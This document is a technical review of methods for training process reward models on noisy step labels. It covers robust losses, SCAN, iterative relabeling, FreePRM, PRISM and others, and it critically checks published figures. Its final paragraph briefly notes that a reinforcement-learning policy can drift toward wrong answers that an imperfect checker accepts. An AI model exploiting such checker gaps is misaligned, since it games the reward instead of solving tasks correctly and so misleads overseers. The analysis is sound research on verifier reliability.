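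Missed errors in the training labels and best-of-n selection both favor flawed solutions with right answers. A best-of-n test doesn't reveal that a PRM has learned from rollout labels to accept such solutions, and it can even rank this PRM above a stricter one. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a step-level test alongside best-of-n accuracy.

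## Which noise-robust training losses help

A developer who cannot improve the labels further can still change how strongly the PRM learns from each one. These methods have raised ProcessBench F1 in several studies, though usually by much less than the headline figures. They help most with random labeling mistakes. None of them can detect a type of error that labelers miss nearly every time, because the PRM learns about that error from those same labels.

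### Standard losses for noisy labels

Cross-entropy loss is highest for the labels that disagree most with the model. Suppose a PRM rightly scores a wrong step 0.05, but the labeler marked the step correct. The loss is −log 0.05 = 3.00, compared with 0.69 if the PRM had scored the step 0.5. Three standard losses penalize such disagreement less. In the formulas below, p is the probability the PRM gives the assigned label, so p = r if the label is 1 and p = 1 − r if it is 0.

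Forward correction builds the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f into the loss. It converts the score into the chance that the labeler marks the step correct, then compares that chance with the label:

$$s = (1-f-m)\,r + m, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = -\left[\,y\log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right]$$

With m = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the wrong step above has s = 0.33 and a loss of 1.10. If both rates are right and the same for every step, a flexible PRM with enough data learns the true probability q, and the cut-off no longer shifts.

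Symmetric cross-entropy adds a term in which the score and the label change places. That term contains the logarithm of a label of 0, which is infinite, so developers replace it with a constant such as −4. For a two-valued label the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{symmetric}} = -a\log p + 4b\,(1-p)$$

where a and b are weights that the developer chooses. The added term never exceeds 4b, however much the model disagrees with the label.

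Generalized cross-entropy replaces the logarithm with a power:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{1-p^k}{k}, \qquad 0<k\le 1$$

Generalized cross-entropy defines the loss as (1 − p^k)/k, where p is the probability the model assigns to the step's given label. It approaches ordinary cross-entropy as k approaches 0 and equals 1 − p when k is 1. With k = 0.7, a mislabeled step with p = 0.05 has a loss of 1.25 instead of 3.00, and no step can have a loss above 1.43.

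The size of a loss matters less than its pull on the PRM. A sigmoid function converts the network's raw output into a score between 0 and 1. The "pull" in the table is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that raw output, for a step labeled "correct".

| Loss | Loss at p = 0.05 | Pull at p = 0.05 | Pull at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Forward correction (m = 0.3, f = 0.05) | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
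| Symmetric (a = 0.1, b = 1) | 4.10 | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| Generalized (k = 0.7) | 1.25 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Cross-entropy produces its largest gradients on steps where the PRM and the label disagree most. The other three losses produce their largest gradients on steps where the PRM's prediction is uncertain, so a large network is under less pressure to memorize a label that contradicts what it has learned from other steps.

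This protection has a drawback when true errors are rare. If a plausible wrong step is correctly labeled "wrong" but the PRM scores it 0.95, generalized cross-entropy also cuts the label's pull from 0.95 to 0.12, because the loss cannot distinguish a labeling mistake from a true error of an unfamiliar kind.

With unlimited data the bounded losses also exaggerate the majority label. If a share P of steps of one kind carry the label "correct", generalized cross-entropy has its minimum where

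$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/(1-k)}$$

With k = 0.7 the exponent is 3.3. The next table applies this to the earlier example of a labeler who misses 10% of calculation errors and 80% of unwarranted assumptions, and rejects 5% of correct steps. Forward correction uses the overall miss rate, 0.24, because a developer would rarely know the rate for each error type.

| Loss | Wrong calculation | Wrong assumption | Correct step |
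|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Forward correction | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Generalized | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three losses repair the scores of wrong calculations and correct steps, but none repairs the score of a wrong assumption, and the two bounded losses make it worse. Forward correction would lower that score to 0 if the developer set m = 0.8 for assumptions only, but that requires trusted labels for each kind of step.

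No published experiment appears to train a PRM on noisy step labels with any of these three losses. The tables are calculations that leave out the limited data and partial memorization that could make a softer loss useful in practice. The methods researchers have tested on PRMs mostly change the labels or the comparison between steps and keep some form of cross-entropy.

### Soft labels close to the flagged step

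*SCAN* adjusts rollout labels to their most common mistake on problems the completer can usually solve, which is to flag an error a step or two late. Let c be the share of eight continuations from a step that reach the right answer, and S the completer's solve rate for the whole problem. The first step with c = 0 is the flagged step and gets the label 0. The steps before it get

$$\hat{y}_t = \begin{cases}\min(c_t/S,\;1) & \text{up to } d \text{ steps before the flagged step}\\[2pt] 1 & \text{earlier than that}\end{cases}$$

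The researchers chose d = 2. Suppose the completer solves a problem 75% of the time, the true error is at step 5, and the continuations succeed twice from step 5, once from step 6 and never from step 7. Hard labels would be 1 for steps 5 and 6, missing two errors, while the adjusted labels are 0.33 and 0.17. If the true error were at step 4, that step would keep its wrong label of 1 because it is three steps before the flag at step 7.

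Dividing by S removes much of the effect of the problem's difficulty. If the completer solves a problem one time in four, a correct step may lead to success in only two of eight continuations. Its ordinary soft label is 0.25, but dividing by S raises it to 1. The adjusted label roughly measures whether the step lowered the completer's chance of success, which is closer to correctness than the chance itself. This partly answers the objection that rollouts measure the wrong quantity.

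The division works only on average, because eight continuations give a rough estimate and the label cannot exceed 1. If the completer has a 60% chance of success both at the start and after a correct step, that step's label averages about 0.88, so correct steps near a flagged error get labels that are slightly too low.

Neither change affects a step with c = 0, so false alarms at those steps remain. *SCAN* avoids many of them by dropping problems with a low solve rate. It addresses missed errors only in solutions with a wrong final answer. When the answer is right and the solve rate is high, *SCAN* labels every step correct without running any continuations. The solution that assumes without justification that the polynomial's fourth root is 4 would enter training as fully correct.

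The researchers show the results of their ablations, which removed parts of the method, only as graphs. They report that the window of soft labels and the division each improved both ProcessBench and best-of-n results, and that a two-step window did better than using only hard labels or only soft labels. Without any denoising, the PRM soon began to overfit. More than one pass through the data also led to rapid overfitting on automatic labels and slower overfitting on human ones. That difference fits the earlier argument that repeated passes let a network memorize wrong labels.

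The paper's abstract reports an increase in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. The 19.9 is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model prompted as a judge without PRM training. The increase therefore measures the gain from PRM training, but not how much of that gain comes from the robust loss. The 8.3-point gain from cleaner rollout labels, in the experiment that also used a QwQ-32B judge, is a better guide. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the denoising tested seems to include the choice of problems.

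*SCAN*'s best PRM also has a higher F1 (59.1) than the one trained on PRM800K's human labels (56.5). The table shows where the lead comes from, with each pair giving accuracy on erroneous solutions, then on correct ones.

| Part | Human labels (%) | F1 | *SCAN* labels (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 68.2 | 72.9 / 90.7 | 80.9 |
| MATH | 48.0 / 90.1 | 62.6 | 58.6 / 73.6 | 65.3 |
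| OlympiadBench | 35.7 / 87.3 | 50.7 | 44.2 / 47.8 | 45.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8 / 86.3 | 44.3 | 37.8 / 53.1 | 44.2 |

*SCAN*'s PRM leads overall only because of GSM8K. On the other three parts combined, the PRM trained on human labels is slightly ahead. *SCAN*'s PRM finds more errors on every part, but it rejects about half of the correct solutions to olympiad problems. The low labels for correct steps near a flagged error and the remaining false alarms may both contribute to this. The cut-off could also explain part of the difference, since a stricter one would make the PRM trained on human labels find more errors and reject more correct solutions too.

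### Replacing labels with the PRM's own scores

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* follows its label correction with a second stage of training that revises the labels repeatedly. One figure caption in the paper mentions noise-robust objectives, but the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and only the labels change:

1. Train a PRM on the corrected hard labels.
2. Score every training step with that PRM.
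3. If the score differs from the current label by more than δ, replace the label with the score. Otherwise keep the label.
4. Train again on the new labels and repeat.

The researchers ran three rounds, with δ set to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first round, if the PRM scores a step labeled 1 at 0.25, the new label is 0.25 because the gap of 0.75 exceeds 0.3. A step labeled 1 with a score of 0.8 keeps its label in that round because the gap is only 0.2.

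In the same example with two kinds of error, this procedure reduces the label noise for wrong calculations but increases it for wrong assumptions. Assume the PRM has enough data to learn the average label for each kind of step. It first scores wrong calculations 0.10. The 10% of wrong calculations labeled 1 are far from that score, so the procedure lowers their labels to 0.10, and the next PRM scores wrong calculations 0.01. Wrong assumptions start at 0.80, so the procedure treats the 20% of labels that are correct as errors and raises them from 0 to 0.80. The next PRM scores wrong assumptions 0.96, and after the third round the score is 0.99. If a labeler misses half of the errors of some kind, the PRM scores them 0.5, every label of 0 or 1 changes to 0.5 in the first round, and nothing improves after that.

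The table shows what the three rounds added to the 7-billion-parameter PRM. As before, the last column gives the F1 recomputed from the two accuracies.

| Part | Accuracy on erroneous solutions (%) | Accuracy on correct solutions (%) | F1 as published | F1 recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 → 65.5 | 94.5 → 95.1 | 67.6 → 77.9 | 70.0 → 77.6 |
| MATH | 41.9 → 55.2 | 78.5 → 79.8 | 52.1 → 64.6 | 54.6 → 65.3 |
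| OlympiadBench | 22.5 → 35.8 | 61.2 → 60.5 | 28.8 → 44.1 | 32.9 → 45.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 20.8 → 32.9 | 55.7 → 61.9 | 28.5 → 42.8 | 30.3 → 43.0 |
| Average | | | 44.3 → 57.4 | 47.0 → 57.7 |

The average gain is 13 points as published and 11 points when recomputed. The paper has two further inconsistencies. The text gives 57.4 as the F1 on Omni-MATH, but in the table 57.4 is the average over all four parts and the Omni-MATH F1 is 42.8. The text also gives the PRM's scores before the first round of relabeling as 64.3 on GSM8K and 48.5 on MATH, while the table gives 67.6 and 52.1 for what seems to be the same PRM. The finding that the rounds helped still holds, but the size of the gain is uncertain by several points.

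The researchers expected this stage to remove mainly false alarms, which their earlier correction could not remove. Accuracy on correct solutions, where false alarms do the most visible damage, rose by 6 points on Omni-MATH and hardly changed elsewhere. Almost all of the gains came from solutions with errors. Fewer false alarms could explain this, because a PRM also gets such a solution wrong if it flags a correct step before the true error. But the PRM could also have become better at spotting errors.

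The paper's example of a repaired false alarm does not support the explanation either. Most of the repair happened before the first round of relabeling, both here and in the example about 10101. The score of the correct conversion of 212₃ to 23 rose from 0.403 to 0.906 after label correction alone, and was 0.891 after the three rounds. In the example about 10101, the score of the wrong step fell from 0.889 to 0.426 with corrected labels and then to 0.358 with relabeling.

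The paper also reports no control PRM trained for equally long on unchanged labels. Each round adds a pass through the data, so the final PRM may have had four passes where the first had one. The method would probably beat this control, since further training on noisy labels usually hurts, as *SCAN* found, but the comparison would show by how much.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the relabeling rounds raised F1 on GSM8K from 43.5 to 60.1 and lowered it on OlympiadBench from 22.8 to 21.4. The drop is small enough to be chance, but relabeling depends on the model's own predictions being mostly right, and a small model is bad at judging olympiad solutions.

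### A third output for doubtful steps

Other methods need no step labels and learn only from whether the final answer is right. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives each step the label of the whole solution. Every step of the wrong polynomial solution gets the label 0, although the first two are correct. The method therefore starts with labels that have a very high rate of false alarms and miss every error in solutions whose final answer is right.

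To absorb this noise, the PRM has three outputs, which add up to 1: the probability that a step is right, the probability that it is wrong, and a "buffer" for doubt. During training, a random switch β is 1 with probability equal to the buffer and 0 otherwise. The loss for a step is

$$-\log\left(p_{\text{right}} + \beta\, p_{\text{buffer}}\right)\ \text{if the label is 1}, \qquad -\log\left(p_{\text{wrong}} + \beta\, p_{\text{buffer}}\right)\ \text{if it is 0}$$

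For a step labeled 1 with outputs of 0.1 (right), 0.3 (wrong) and 0.6 (buffer), cross-entropy on the "right" output gives a loss of 2.30. With the buffer, the loss is 0.36 with probability 0.6 and 2.30 otherwise, which averages 1.14. The average gradient on the "right" output is about half as large.

Without the switch, the PRM could reduce its loss to zero by putting everything into the buffer. Sun and colleagues try to prove that the switch prevents this, but they seem to misread the sign of a derivative. The average loss falls as the buffer grows, so minimizing the loss makes the buffer larger. With 0.99 in the buffer and the rest split evenly, the average loss is only about 0.06 whichever label the step has. The switch may still help in practice, because a training program usually treats the drawn value of β as fixed, and the draws of 0 then push the buffer down. The finished model did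 not collapse. On a problem about seating 14 delegates in a row, it scored two correct steps 0.97 and 0.99 and the wrong multiplication after them 0.11.

The PRM reached an average F1 of 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a PRM that used the same base model, the same Math-Shepherd solutions and their rollout labels. The comparison looks fair except for the cut-off. The researchers flagged every step with a "right" output below 0.9, the value that gave the highest F1 on ProcessBench itself. They probably did not search for the baseline's best cut-off, because its 28.9 is identical to the figure in earlier papers. The baseline is very lenient on hard problems, so a stricter cut-off could have raised its F1 a lot.

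In the ablations, less of the gain comes from the buffer than the headline result suggests. With a fifth of the training data, F1 was 28.5 for the simplest version, 34.3 with the random switch, and 49.1 when the researchers also tripled the weight of the last step, which never uses the buffer. The last step has the most reliable label, because an error anywhere earlier in the solution makes a label of 0 correct there. The researchers do not make clear whether the simplest version had no buffer or a buffer without the switch, so the buffer's own effect is unknown.

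The results are also erratic. Raising the weight of the last step from 3 to 5 lowered F1 from 49.1 to 35.9. Using 40% of the data gave an F1 of 41.7, compared with 49.1 for 20%. On OlympiadBench, the PRM passed 89.4% of correct solutions with 60% of the data and 40.4% with 80%. Swings this large suggest that the balance between strictness and leniency differs between training runs, which causes large changes in F1 when the cut-off is fixed.

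The buffer helps only with kinds of steps that get conflicting labels. If solutions that make a certain kind of unwarranted assumption nearly always reach the right answer, their labels are nearly always 1. The PRM then has little uncertainty for the buffer to absorb, and it learns to score such assumptions as correct.

### One label for the whole solution

Jia and colleagues also train on final answers, but they don't copy the solution's label to every step. Their PRM estimates for each step the probability p that the reasoning so far contains an error. A softmax, a function that turns numbers into positive weights adding up to 1, then gives the most weight to the highest of these estimates:

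$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Cross-entropy compares the result with the solution's label. For the polynomial solution, suppose the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, and α = 0.25. The weights are then 0.05, 0.05, 0.36 and 0.54, and the solution's error probability is 0.61. Since the answer is wrong, training raises the estimates, but it raises them seven times as strongly for step 3 and eleven times as strongly for step 4 as for steps 1 and 2. The correct early steps are barely penalized, whereas in *FreePRM* they would have the same label as the error.

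The temperature α sets how concentrated the weights are. As it grows, the result approaches the plain average, and correct steps that often occur in wrong solutions are penalized too much. As it shrinks, the result approaches the highest single estimate. The maximum fits the fact that one error makes a solution wrong, but in a preliminary experiment, a PRM trained with it soon gave meaningful estimates only at the last step. The network's input at that step includes the whole solution, so it could predict the solution's label there without learning to score earlier steps. Weights that are never zero ensure that every step's estimate contributes to the loss.

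Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, a PRM that marks every step correctly has the lowest expected loss. The proof assumes that correct steps do not occur overwhelmingly in wrong solutions, and that a solution is labeled wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. Labels based on the final answer violate the second condition whenever flawed reasoning reaches the right result.

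The weighting also determines which steps a wrong label affects most. If the polynomial solution were mislabeled "correct", training would lower the error estimates for steps 3 and 4, the only steps where the PRM had detected the error, and barely change the rest. A few random mistakes of this kind should average out, which fits the small loss of F1 in the researchers' injection test. But when one kind of error regularly ends in a right answer, each example trains the PRM to lower its error estimate for that kind of step.

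### Comparing a correct step with a wrong one

PRISM, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, replaces the question of whether a step is correct with the question of which of two steps is better. Each training pair has the same problem and the same earlier steps, followed by a correct step in one case and a wrong one in the other. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\,\sigma\!\left(r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

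where σ is the sigmoid function. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.80, cross-entropy pushes the wrong step hard towards 0. The pairwise loss only widens the gap of 0.05. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this avoids punishing the valid reasoning that both steps share.

For scores between 0 and 1, the loss lies between 0.31 and 1.31, so one reversed pair cannot dominate training. Reversed pairs should also be rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, if a developer randomly pairs steps labeled "correct" with steps labeled "wrong", 72% of the pairs are in the right order and fewer than 2% are reversed. The other 26% contain two correct steps or two wrong ones, and the loss pushes apart scores that should be close.

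The loss also does not determine the level of the scores, because adding 0.1 to both scores does not change its value. That level matters for error localization, which compares each step with a fixed cut-off, and for best-of-n, which compares steps from different solutions.

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in several ways and measured both kinds of mistake on PRMBench:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps rejected (%) |
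|---|---|---|
| None (the released PRM) | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, easy pairs first | 60.6 | 7.2 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 |
| Pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, easy pairs first (PRISM) | 47.1 | 12.7 |

Adding more pairs barely helped cross-entropy. Using the pairwise loss on the small set produced about a third of the total reduction in missed errors, and combining that loss with the larger set produced the rest. The order of the pairs hardly mattered on the small set. On ReasonEval-7B, another PRM, the later rounds of training lowered the share of wrong steps accepted from 78.8% to 61.7% but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.2% to 13.6%.

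Agrawal and colleagues built the larger set with a method they call temporal lookahead. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. They expanded these to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as the "wrong" step in earlier positions. For example, after "Call the fourth root r", a statement that the sum is 24 would count as wrong because it comes too early, even though 24 is the right answer.

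This changes the meaning of "wrong", because the label now records whether a step comes in the expected place as well as whether it is true and follows from earlier ones. A solver who skips routine algebra can write a correct step that resembles such a negative. PRISM's accuracy on correct ProcessBench solutions fell by less than 3 points on GSM8K but from 85.5% to 72.6% on OlympiadBench, where solutions are more likely to leave out intermediate work. The added negatives may explain this, though greater strictness of any kind could produce the same pattern. By ProcessBench's definition of correctness, some of these 194,000 extra labels mark correct steps as wrong, and the researchers introduced them deliberately.

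PRISM also drops the pairs that the PRM ranks the wrong way round, which Agrawal and colleagues consider too difficult to learn from reliably. Only about 12,000 of the 26,000 human-labeled pairs seem to have survived this filter and the requirement of a gap of at least 0.1 between the two scores. Some of the dropped pairs surely contain labeling mistakes, but a PRM that accepts 69% of wrong steps will also misrank many pairs with accurate labels. If it gives high scores to wrong assumptions, for example, the filter removes the pairs that would correct that error.

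The improvement was uneven across PRMBench's categories. The score for circular logic rose from 55.0 to 66.0, and a version trained on the 12,000 pairs alone scored 63.2. The average over the four categories that test whether steps are sound stayed at 71.0. The pairs thus improved the PRM mostly on one kind of error, which fits the earlier finding that consistent labels for a kind of step mainly change how a PRM scores that kind.

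### Trusting only one kind of label

Even when a labeler misses many errors but seldom rejects a correct step, its "wrong" labels can be less reliable than its "correct" ones, because reliability also depends on how many steps are correct. In the example of 1,000 steps, the labeler's miss rate is six times its false-alarm rate, yet a "wrong" label is three times as likely to be a mistake as a "correct" one, because there are four times as many correct steps to mislabel. The false-alarm rate f would have to fall below about 1.3% in this example for a "wrong" label to be more reliable than a "correct" one. The general-purpose judge that Zhang and colleagues used had an estimated false-alarm rate of 1.2% per step on Omni-MATH, just below that threshold.

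A PRM trained only on "wrong" labels would learn to score every step 0. With f = 0, forward correction uses both labels but reduces the influence of labels of 1. Its loss for a step labeled 0 becomes −log(1 − r) plus a constant, so these labels count as much as they do under cross-entropy. This setting would suit a careful judge on hard problems, but it would still require a realistic estimate of m for each kind of error.

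Reinforcement learning allows a stricter version, because a policy can learn from rejected answers alone. Training lowers the probability of answers the checker rejects and never rewards those it accepts, so it doesn't directly reinforce errors the checker misses. This is useful because systematic missed errors did far more damage than systematic false alarms in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. The protection is incomplete, however, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1. Lowering the probability of rejected answers raises that of others, including wrong answers the checker accepts, so the policy can still drift towards them.
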